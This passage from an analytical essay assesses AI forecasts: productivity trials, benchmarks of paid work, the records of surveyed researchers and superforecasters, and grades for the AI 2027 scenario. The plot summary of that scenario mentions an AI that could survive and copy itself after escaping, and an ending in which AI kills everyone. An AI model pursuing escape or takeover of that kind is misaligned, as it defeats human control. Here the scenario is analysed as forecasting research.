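Randomised trials measure usefulness more directly, because they compare how long people take with and without AI. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Joel Becker, Nate Rush and colleagues at METR recruited 16 programmers, who supplied 246 tasks from software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly chose which tasks the programmers could use AI for. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, though they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and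 afterwards believed it had saved them 20%.

The best models at that time had time horizons of around an hour, and the trial showed that such models could still fail to save programmers any time. The programmers already knew their projects, so they were fast without help (a small t in the earlier formula), and they lost time writing instructions, waiting and correcting the AI's code (a large c). The result might have been different for people new to the projects. The trial also showed that programmers can be wrong about whether AI is helping them, which is a reason to be careful with surveys such as those at Anthropic and OpenAI.

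After a later trial, METR reported in early 2026 that newer models probably do make programmers materially faster, the opposite of its earlier result, but that it could no longer trust its method to measure by how much. Some programmers refused to take part, or held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, because they didn't want to risk having to work without it. Suppose AI halves the time needed for half of a programmer's work and makes no difference to the rest. If the programmer holds back all the work that AI speeds up, the trial will find no benefit, even though AI saves a quarter of the programmer's time overall.

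Many programmers had also started running several agents at once. A task might then take four hours from start to finish because the programmer was working on three others, so the time per task could rise even as programmers finished more work. METR therefore began changing the design and looking at other evidence, including records of what agents do. The two trials suggest that AI went from hindering some expert programmers to helping programmers within about a year, but they don't provide a rate of improvement to compare with the doubling of time horizons.

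### Benchmarks of paid work

Some benchmarks use work that people would pay for. In September 2025 OpenAI released GDPval, in which experienced professionals wrote tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals compared the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons. By December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so in about 71%.

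A month after GDPval appeared, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index, a collection of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and game design. They asked whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of the freelancer's. The best agent's work met that standard on 2.5% of the projects.

AI models from the same few months came close to matching experts on GDPval but failed almost completely on the freelance projects. Each GDPval task was a single, well-defined piece of work, with instructions and files prepared by professionals. The freelance projects were typically much longer, needed several kinds of file and software, and could fail because of a single unusable part. Newer models have made these scores out of date, but the contrast is a reason not to conclude from a high score on professional tasks that AI could take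 over the profession.

### A lower level or a slower rate?

If AIs were less capable at real work than on tests but improved at the same rate, they would reach each forecast milestone late by the same amount of time. If they also improved more slowly, the delay would be longer for more distant milestones. OpenAI's data allow a rough estimate of both effects. In the earlier example, an AI's 50% horizon rose from 40 hours to 2,000 hours in about 20 months, doubling every 3.6 months. Starting from the 2.2 hours implied by OpenAI's October figures, it would need 9.8 doublings to reach 2,000 hours. At the same pace, that would take 35 months, until the autumn of 2029. At the five months per doubling in OpenAI's data, it would take 49 months, until late 2030.

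On these assumptions, the lower level adds a delay of about 15 months and the slower growth another 14. The evidence for the lower level is much better. OpenAI's success rates, METR's judgment tasks and the early trial with programmers all show AI doing worse in realistic conditions than on tidy tests. The evidence for slower growth comes mainly from one company over seven months, during which its researchers may have changed what they asked agents to do.

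The required reliability matters more than either. AI that succeeds on year-long tasks 80% of the time would be about twenty years away if the 80% horizon kept growing as slowly as it apparently did between March and October, but a little over five years away if that horizon doubled every five months. Seven months of data is too little to show which is more likely, but AGI by 2028 would require agents to become reliable much faster than OpenAI's figures suggest they have so far.

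## How accurate have forecasts made since 2016 been?

AI agents might still become reliable sooner than OpenAI's figures suggest, because AI has improved faster than most forecasts predicted in recent years. Since 2016, thousands of researchers, superforecasters and enthusiasts have made dated or numerical forecasts of what AI would be able to do, and many of those dates have passed. Forecasts about test scores and mathematics were mostly too slow, especially those from 2021 and 2022. Forecasts about robots, computer games and public opinion were more often too fast, as were the best-known promises by company leaders.

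### The scored forecasts

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* grades the first two surveys against events up to 2023. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest for superforecasters, and Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence, compares their forecasts with the results. A year later, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions.

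Epoch AI graded 421 people's forecasts for 2025. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which gave the 2050 median for AGI, has answered new questions regularly since mid-2025. These include the questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd and Cotra have graded their own forecasts. The anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger grades famous public claims in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026).

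| Forecasters | When | Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, graded by Alexander | 2016 | AI writes a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2023 |
| AI researchers, graded by Alexander | 2016 | AI folds laundry as well as the best humans | 2021–22 | Not by 2023 |
| AI researchers, graded by Alexander | 2022 | AI beats an expert at open-ended factual questions | 2027 | 2022 |
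| Superforecasters, reported by Planned Obsolescence | 2021 | Best score on MATH (school competition problems), June 2022 | 13% | 50% |
| Superforecasters, reported by Planned Obsolescence | 2021 | Best score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), June 2022 | 57% | 68% |
| Superforecasters, scored by Forecasting Research Institute | 2022 | Gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% chance | July 2025 |
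| Experts, scored by Forecasting Research Institute | 2022 | The same | 8.6% chance | July 2025 |
| AI researchers, reported by Todd | Dec 2024 | AI solves a famous open mathematical problem | About 2054 | Apparently Sept 2026 |
| Survey respondents, scored by Epoch AI | Winter 2024–25 | RE-Bench (AI research problems), end of 2025; human expert = 1 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| The same | Winter 2024–25 | FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
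| The same | Winter 2024–25 | SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| The same | Winter 2024–25 | OSWorld (simple computer use), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| The same | Winter 2024–25 | Cybench (security competitions), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| The same | Winter 2024–25 | Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| The same | Winter 2024–25 | Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |
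| Todd | Aug 2025 | FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by Sept 2026 |
| LEAP experts, reported by Forecasting Research Institute | Nov–Dec 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro Hard (difficult programming), 2026 | 14% | 33% soon after the survey |
| Cotra | Jan 2026 | Longest 50% time horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | About 12 hours by Feb |
| LEAP experts, reported by Forecasting Research Institute | Apr–May 2026 | Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
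| Elon Musk, graded by AI Forecast Ledger | 2024 | AI smarter than any human | By end of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman, graded by AI Forecast Ledger | Jan 2025 | AI agents join the workforce | Possibly in 2025 | Missed |
| Dario Amodei, graded by AI Forecast Ledger | Mar 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | Within 3–6 months | Missed |
| Gary Marcus | Jan 2025 | No AGI in 2025 | Certain | Correct |

### Surveys of AI researchers

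In 2016 AI Impacts asked 352 researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. By Alexander's count, six came earlier than the median forecast and six later. This count is biased toward early arrivals, because by 2023 a milestone expected in 2026 could have come early but not late. A fairer test uses the 11 milestones that the researchers expected by 2023. Five of these had happened, close to the half that accurate medians would give. Progress was faster than the researchers expected in language and programming, and slower in games and robotics. For example, AI had not beaten the best humans at the video game Angry Birds, although the researchers had been 90% sure that it would have by then.

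Forecasts in the 2022 survey, which had about 740 mostly new respondents and used the same wording, were much less accurate. Nine milestones soon turned out to have come earlier than the researchers' median dates, eight of them outside the 90% intervals. Some had already happened when the survey opened. For example, a poker program had beaten champions in 2019, but the researchers gave 2027 as the date for that. They may have assumed that nobody would ask about something already done. But Alexander found five milestones that AI first reached about three months after the survey, with ChatGPT, and the researchers had expected these to take between four and ten years. The order in which they expected tasks to fall also had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order.

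The same profession forecast well in 2016 but badly in 2022. Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a wait that sounds reasonable for a hard problem, whatever the current year. Between the two surveys, the typical milestone's predicted date moved three years later. It would have moved six years if everyone had repeated the same wait, and not at all if they had kept their original dates. If he is right, the 2016 group was partly lucky, because several problems that sounded about seven years away really were.

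The HLMI date barely changed between the 2016 survey (2061) and the 2022 survey (2060), then dropped to 2047 in 2023, after ChatGPT. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions as nearly identical to the earlier ones, so new wording can't explain the change. The date for full automation of labour went from 2138 to 2164 and then to 2116, so the gap between the two dates was 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. Smaller differences in wording also affected the answers. In 2016, when researchers were asked for the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of passing an image-recognition milestone, the answer was 2020. When the question was instead the chance by 2026, the answer was also 50%, which together with the first answer implies no chance of AI first passing the milestone between 2020 and 2026.

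Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field. That bias should make forecasts too early, so it can't explain the errors of 2022. More recent forecasts also look too late. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 and reported at least a 50% chance that AI would reach several milestones by 2028, including building a payment-processing website and fine-tuning a language model. By early 2026, AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, both much larger pieces of software than a payment-processing website. AI had also passed the human reference score on RE-Bench, which includes a task to fine-tune a small language model.

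### Superforecasters and the 2022 tournament

Superforecasters did no better than the researchers. When the MATH benchmark appeared in January 2021, the best model solved about 7% of its problems, and its creators wrote that accuracy was rising very slowly as models grew. The superforecasters in Steinhardt's contest expected 13% by June 2022 and thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely, but AI reached 50%. Steinhardt, who had expected even less progress than they did, then forecast the MATH and MMLU scores for July 2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, both near the middle.

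The tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, and rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. The organisers have scored four questions about how well AI would do on MATH, MMLU, a reading test called QuALITY, and the Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes a 9.7% chance and experts 24.6%.

Yet the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Many questions had nothing to do with AI, and on climate technology both groups were too optimistic. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines captured about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from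 the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Their underestimates of AI therefore didn't come from a general doubt about new technology.

Individual participants were also no more accurate than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, but it did not clearly beat the trend. This supports forecasters who rely on trends, though many of the questions concerned quantities that change slowly, for which extending the trend is hard to beat. AI spending, however, grew quickly. Both groups expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost between $100 million and $180 million, but Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than $100 million.

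Metaculus has a better record, but AI is one of its weaker subjects. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI, in which the site's forecasts beat Laplace's rule of succession by 0.88 points on the AI questions and 1.25 points overall. The AI questions may have been harder, which could explain the smaller margin.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

People who expected advanced AI soon predicted 2025 benchmark scores well. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. AI Digest recruited respondents mainly through X and its own newsletter. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and most of those with experience in AI had five years or less. Their median forecast was almost exactly right for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, slightly too high for SWE-Bench Verified and much too low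 for Cybench.

The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly because of timing. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24%. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, that was already above earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. The accurate figure of 40% combines forecasts from people who had seen o3's result and people who hadn't.

Respondents were less accurate about effects outside the laboratory. They forecast whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for its models in three areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomous behaviour and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by always saying 50%.

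Respondents' largest business error was on revenue. The survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, but a correct one would have helped only a little. Epoch AI notes that many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the true starting figure of $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, still far below the actual $30.4 billion. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had said that models become more impressive at the pace people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the pace people with long timelines predict. The revenue is evidence against his claim about usefulness, since it suggests that customers found the models useful enough to pay for.

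LEAP's members put in much more effort. The experts in the first three waves spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). They still underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard. Their median forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after they answered. The difference was only a few problems, since GPT-5.2 solved 5 out of 15 and the best earlier models had together solved 3. Todd puts the top score at the end of 2025 even higher, at 53%.

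Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. That was higher than most members' forecasts, but AI passed it before 2026 began. He expected 97% in 2030, and AI reached 94% in September 2026. The panel compares poorly with AI Digest's respondents, who were enthusiasts. They made their forecasts more than six months earlier, with less information, and predicted a higher score for a date a year sooner.

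Todd gives two reasons for his error. Progress had sped up in 2024, but he wasn't sure the new pace would last, so he chose numbers halfway between the old and new trends. He also treated every percentage point on a benchmark as an equal amount of progress, although going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. The logistic curve in METR's method avoids the second problem by measuring progress in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The best FrontierMath score rose from 2% in November 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025. Extending that rise in percentage points gives about 67% for September 2026, while extending it in log-odds gives 89%, much closer to the actual 94%. This is a single benchmark, chosen with hindsight, but the method requires only two earlier scores.

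Todd thinks his revenue forecast, a median of $225 billion for the leading companies, may instead prove too high. By his account, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two had reached $100 billion by July.

Cotra lost confidence in her forecast faster than other forecasters did in theirs. On 14 January 2026, the longest measured 50% horizon was about 5 hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by December, but Cotra forecast 24, with a 60% chance of between 15 and 40. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours in February, having solved at least once 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Doubling every four months from there would give 68 hours by December, and Cotra raised her own forecast to more than 100. She also doubted that METR could build enough long tasks to measure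 such a horizon, and without them nobody will be able to score her new forecast properly. In January she had also forecast that the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would be 169 by the end of 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November.

### The largest miss

Forecasts about mathematics have been among the least accurate made since 2016. In that year's survey, researchers expected AI to match the top competitors in the Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, in 2051, and to prove theorems worthy of the best journals in 2066. By 2022 they had correctly moved these dates earlier, to 2027 and 2037. But in December 2024 the median researcher still did not expect AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each, until about 2054.

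Todd writes that in September 2026 OpenAI's AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The result still awaits formal validation. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. If the Navier–Stokes solution holds, AI did in less than two years what researchers had expected to take about 29. A researcher whose median forecast was 2054, and who assumed the same chance of success each year, would have put the chance of success by September 2026 at about 4%.

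Other groups' forecasts were more accurate, but still not close. LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of them put the chance at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less. Todd, who generally expected fast progress, gave a 7% chance that AI would solve one by the end of 2027. He had expected AI to do much better on hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, than on problems that need a new idea.

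That gap was the sceptics' best argument about mathematics, and it now looks small. Forecasters who think AGI needs an insight that machines can't supply should now be less sure. But mathematics has checkable answers, which management mostly lacks, so a 28-year error in forecasts about theorems doesn't imply a similar error in forecasts about running a company.

### Company leaders and sceptics

A public claim can be scored if it has a date and an outcome that outsiders can check, and a claim that something "may" happen should count as a hedge. Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. That was wrong on any ordinary reading, because AI still failed at many things that most adults can do. Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. This was false across the software industry in September, and he hadn't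 limited the claim to his own company. Altman wrote in January 2025 that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss. It is a milder miss than the others because Altman hedged and companies did start using agents in 2025.

The same site has settled only 5 of its 11 claims. One of the five was correct, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. This 20% hit rate is weak evidence about company leaders in general, because the site collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, and one of the four misses is Hinton's prediction about radiologists.

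Todd judges the leaders less harshly, finding them only slightly too optimistic over the past 18 months. He says a reader who expected their six-month promises to come true in six to 18 months would have done well. Both verdicts can be right, because a tracker that records only hits and misses counts a promise that comes true a year late as a miss, just like one that never comes true. The median researcher seems to have been off by 28 years about mathematics, compared with one year for a leader whose six-month forecast took 18 months to come true.

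Applying Todd's correction to AGI would be rash, because it comes from short-term promises about products that the companies were already building, and nobody has built AGI. When Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Tripling that wait gives 2040. Some of the company heads' statements can't be proved wrong. Amodei (2024) wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might also take much longer. Altman has said that ten-person companies worth a billion dollars are coming "pretty soon", which sets no deadline.

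Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of today's AI, has a mixed record by the same rule. On 1 January 2025 he correctly predicted, contrary to Musk, that AGI would not arrive that year. This was an easy prediction, and it doesn't distinguish him from people who think AGI is close, because *AI 2027* didn't forecast AGI for 2025 either. He did worse on a disputed question. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted that AI would progress rapidly in mathematics. Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", but it came true within about 15 months.

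Marcus's best-known claim, the title of his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, gives no date, so it can't be scored. Douglas Hofstadter, another cognitive scientist, had felt that anything like a human mind was hundreds of years away, but by 2023 he said progress in AI had caught him completely off guard.

### Intervals that were too narrow

Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, found a way to measure overconfidence before the answers are known. In late 2024 he asked his website's readers 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. For most of them, readers gave a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer. One question was what share of human contestants the best AI would beat in a programming contest. No single answer to that question lay inside more than half of the ranges (Carlini, 2025), so at least half of the readers must be wrong, when only a tenth should be.

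Readers who expected AGI soon and readers who thought AI was a fad both often gave narrow ranges on the other questions too, although they could have answered as broadly as "0 to 100%". Some were 90% sure that the most valuable AI laboratory would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion. Others put the top of their range for the programming contest below the level of the average contestant, which Carlini thought existing models had probably already reached.

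His readers chose to take part, and many may have spent only a few minutes on it. But the professional researchers of 2022 made the same error, since eight of nine early milestones fell outside their 90% intervals. Forecasters who give narrow ranges for AGI, including those sure it is decades away, are likely to make this error too.

### From test scores to AGI dates

Forecasters have to ask about things they can measure, and AI companies train their models on much the same things. Epoch AI suggests that its respondents did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. RE-Bench, one of the benchmarks they predicted best, consists of tidy problems with quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code. Because the forecasting record is made up largely of benchmarks, it shows that forecasters underestimated how fast AI would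 master well-specified tasks, but not whether they are also underestimating its progress at judgment or reliability, where OpenAI's own records look much less impressive.

The misses also share causes. An observer who trusted the tournament's superforecasters and experts equally in 2022 would now favour the experts by about 65 to 1, based on multiplying together the probabilities each group gave to the four AI outcomes. That calculation treats the outcomes as independent, but all four happened because language models improved faster than expected. If they count as one surprise, the ratio is closer to 2.5 to 1. Most misses since 2024 likewise trace back to reasoning models, so the many forecasts that underestimated the speed of progress may reflect only two or three mistakes.

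Forecasters' accuracy over a year or two has so far revealed little about who is right on longer-term questions. In the tournament, short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* considers whether people who were right about benchmarks in the 2025 survey may also be right about HLMI by 2030. Respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 predicted the benchmarks slightly better than those who expected it sooner, but the difference was too small to mean anything. People who agree on next year's scores can still disagree completely about what those scores imply. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades because he doubts that benchmarks track progress towards AGI.

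Even careful forecasters give inconsistent answers about distant events. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports that superforecasters in the XPT, a forecasting tournament, gave about a 20% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say AGI existed by 2050. In a survey after the tournament, they gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070. They also gave a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 3% chance by 2100, although the chance cannot be lower for the later date. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) reports that in another of the institute's surveys, a change of wording shifted the median estimate for human extinction 750,000-fold.

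Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that nobody yet knows how far this skill declines on unusual ones. That uncertainty applies to their forecasts of when AGI will arrive, because the question is very unusual.

One direct test of the tournament's forecasts comes in 2030. Its superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, and its AI experts, only five of whom answered, gave 9%. The result will favour the experts by nine to one if he does, but the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one if he doesn't. In that case, it will be almost as hard as it is now to tell which group is more accurate.

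## How has the AI 2027 scenario held up?

A forecast that describes the years leading up to AGI can be checked before AGI arrives. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes those years month by month, with many numbers. Kokotajlo wrote it with Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean, then a Harvard student. Scott Alexander rewrote their text to make it more engaging, according to the authors' note that Manuel copied to the Effective Altruism Forum. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that people often said AI might take over without working out what that would look like, so the team wanted to write a plausible story that ran all the way to the end.

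Kokotajlo had written a similar scenario in August 2021, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which describes the following five years. He had meant to continue to AGI but "chickened out". More than a year before ChatGPT, he expected AI models that reason step by step, training runs costing $100 million and sweeping controls on chip exports, and all three had arrived by 2024. He expected AI to play Diplomacy, a board game that requires negotiation, as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta's Cicero already ranked in the top 10% of players in an online league in 2022. AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared, as one of AI 2027's authors acknowledged in a remark quoted by the blog Second Thoughts.

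In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo calls the 2021 essay "basically entirely intuition-based". Its success is therefore evidence for his judgment, but hardly any evidence for the models he later helped build. It is also a single essay, and people remember it partly because it turned out well.

### The plot

The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company:

- Mid-2025: AI agents can order a burrito but are unreliable, and few people use them.
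- Late 2025: OpenBrain builds the largest data centres in the world and trains Agent-1, which is especially good at helping with AI research.
- Early 2026: with Agent-1's help, OpenBrain improves its algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI.
- Mid-2026: China, which has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, starts to nationalise its AI research.
- Late 2026: AI takes some jobs, and the stock market has risen 30% in a year.
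- January 2027: Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress. It could probably survive and copy itself if it escaped.
- February 2027: China steals Agent-2.
- March 2027: OpenBrain has AI programmers that surpass its best engineers.
- End of 2027: AI surpasses all humans at every task.

The story then splits. In one ending AI kills everyone by mid-2030, and in the other people slow down in time and keep control.

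According to the first footnote of *AI 2027*, quoted in *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for these events, but their medians were later. When they began the first draft in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median was also 2027. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, too late to rewrite the story for a later year. *AI 2027* also warned that its forecasts were much less certain after 2026, and that the events of 2027 could plausibly go up to five times faster or slower.

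### A curve that reaches infinity

Lifland and a co-author, Nikola Jurkovic, supported the date with a mathematical model. It forecast when a leading company would have a superhuman coder, which AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) defines as an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, while being much faster and cheaper. The simpler of their two methods extended METR's 80% time horizon, which they put at 15 minutes and expected to double in 4.5 months. They gave about 45% of the weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On that curve, n doublings take:

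4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

Lifland set the threshold for a superhuman coder at a horizon of ten years. Reaching that from 15 minutes takes about 16.3 doublings, counting 2,000 working hours a year. Those doublings take 37 months on this curve, compared with 73 months if each takes 4.5 months. The model's estimate was shorter still because it included AI speeding up research along the way.

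In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous physicist, published a long critique of the scenario's timeline model. On the model's accelerating curve, each doubling of AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, takes 10% less time than the last. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months wherever it starts. If AI in early 2025 had managed only tasks of 15 billionths of a second, the curve would have reached ten years only eight months later than it does from AI's actual horizon. A forecast that depends so little on how good AI is today is hard to trust. titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data about equally well. One became infinite by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of only a few months for that year.

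AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts that many curves fit the data but defends the accelerating one. It argues that an AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady exponential growth never reaches. AI Futures Project would now give acceleration a probability of more than 45%. The argument is a good reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but it doesn't show that the bend has already begun or that each doubling should take 10% less time than the last.

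titotal's other main complaint was about a graph. The scenario's website showed a smooth line rising through METR's data, and Kokotajlo and Alexander later compared new AI models with versions of it. titotal found that neither of the model's two methods had produced the line. Lifland then compared it with actual runs of the model and agreed that it wasn't representative. The mistake still affects how people judge the scenario. In Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, METR's 80% horizon is growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the published line. The same measurements can therefore put AI slightly ahead of *AI 2027* or a third behind it.

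The second method started from the date when AI would reach the authors' estimate of the best human score on RE-Bench, then added time for the gaps between that test and real work. The authors fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores but put their own estimates of the date into the simulation. *The Practical Value of Flawed Models* points out that those estimates differed significantly from the fitted curve.

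### Corrections worth several years

The AI 2027 team had offered to pay for criticism, and gave $500 each to titotal and Peter Johnson. titotal had found a bug that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived. Fixing it made the median forecast nine months later. Together, the corrections moved the first method's median, with Lifland's settings, from August 2027 to November 2029, and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

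A larger change came in December 2025, when the group replaced the model. With Lifland's settings, the new model forecast a superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the old one had. About two of those years came from a smaller projected speedup from early AI help, partly because the old model had not accounted for software getting harder to improve. One year came from slower expected growth in computing power and staff, and another from counting the chips that experiments need. Only the remaining year came from updated estimates, mainly of how time horizons grow. The group said better modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had.

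In April 2025, the first model put Lifland's median for a superhuman coder at December 2028, but he chose 2030 because he suspected the model had unknown mistakes. It did have mistakes, but it is not yet known whether 2030 was a better forecast.

### The grades

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated how fast events were moving relative to the scenario for each of its numerical predictions. For example, the scenario had an AI company worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication, but OpenAI took six months to reach that value, which is about a third of the predicted pace. Progress averaged roughly 65% of the scenario's pace across categories. Across individual predictions, the average was 75% and the median 84%.

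| Event | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-Bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18bn | About $20bn |
| Leading company worth $500bn | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Pentagon contracts directly with the leading AI company | Late 2026 | July 2025 (Anthropic) |
| AI becomes a good hacker by learning to code | Late 2025 | April 2026 (Claude Mythos Preview) |
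| Company keeps its best model from the public | January 2027 | April 2026 |
| China starts to centralise AI research | Mid-2026 | No sign by August 2026 |

Revenue has exceeded the scenario's prediction, and computing power has grown mostly on pace. AI's speedup of research was furthest behind. At the end of 2025, the scenario's authors thought the speedup was about as large as they had originally believed it was in early 2025, so by their revised figures it had barely begun to grow as predicted. Second Thoughts put it at 17% of the prediction, and objected that the overall 65% mostly reflected measures like benchmark scores and data centres, which are weak evidence of what AI can do in practice. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction, which suggests that customers do find AI useful.

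In the scenario, coding is fully automated at the start of 2027, about 21 months after April 2025. At 65% of that pace, this would take 32 months, until late 2027, and superintelligence would follow in mid-2029. The authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030. By July 2026, their preliminary estimate of the pace had risen to 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70–90%, depending on the measures and how they were combined.

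The last four rows of the table come largely from FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), a review by forecasters who had contributed their own, later dates to the original project. They found the scenario far-fetched in 2025, but a year later its parallels with real events unnerved them. Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious security flaws. FutureSearch moved its median for a superhuman coder from 2032 to 2031.

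Such parallels are weaker evidence than the numbers. FutureSearch admits that it can't measure how many of the story's details were right, and anyone looking for matches will find some loose ones. For instance, in the scenario, officials sideline individual "AI safety sympathizers". FutureSearch compares this with the Pentagon's decision to label all of Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which a judge blocked.

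The scenario was most clearly wrong about China. By August 2026, China did not appear to have merged its AI projects or given them the priority the scenario describes. Some of the background was about right, since 12% still seemed a reasonable estimate of China's share of the world's AI computing power, and its best models were at least four months behind.

### How the medians moved

The authors' forecasts have changed more than the scenario's grades have. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives medians for Kokotajlo and Lifland up to January 2026, and the group's later updates give the medians after that.

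| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Human–machine intelligence parity | About 2070 | No record |
| Early 2020 | HLMI | About 2050 | No record |
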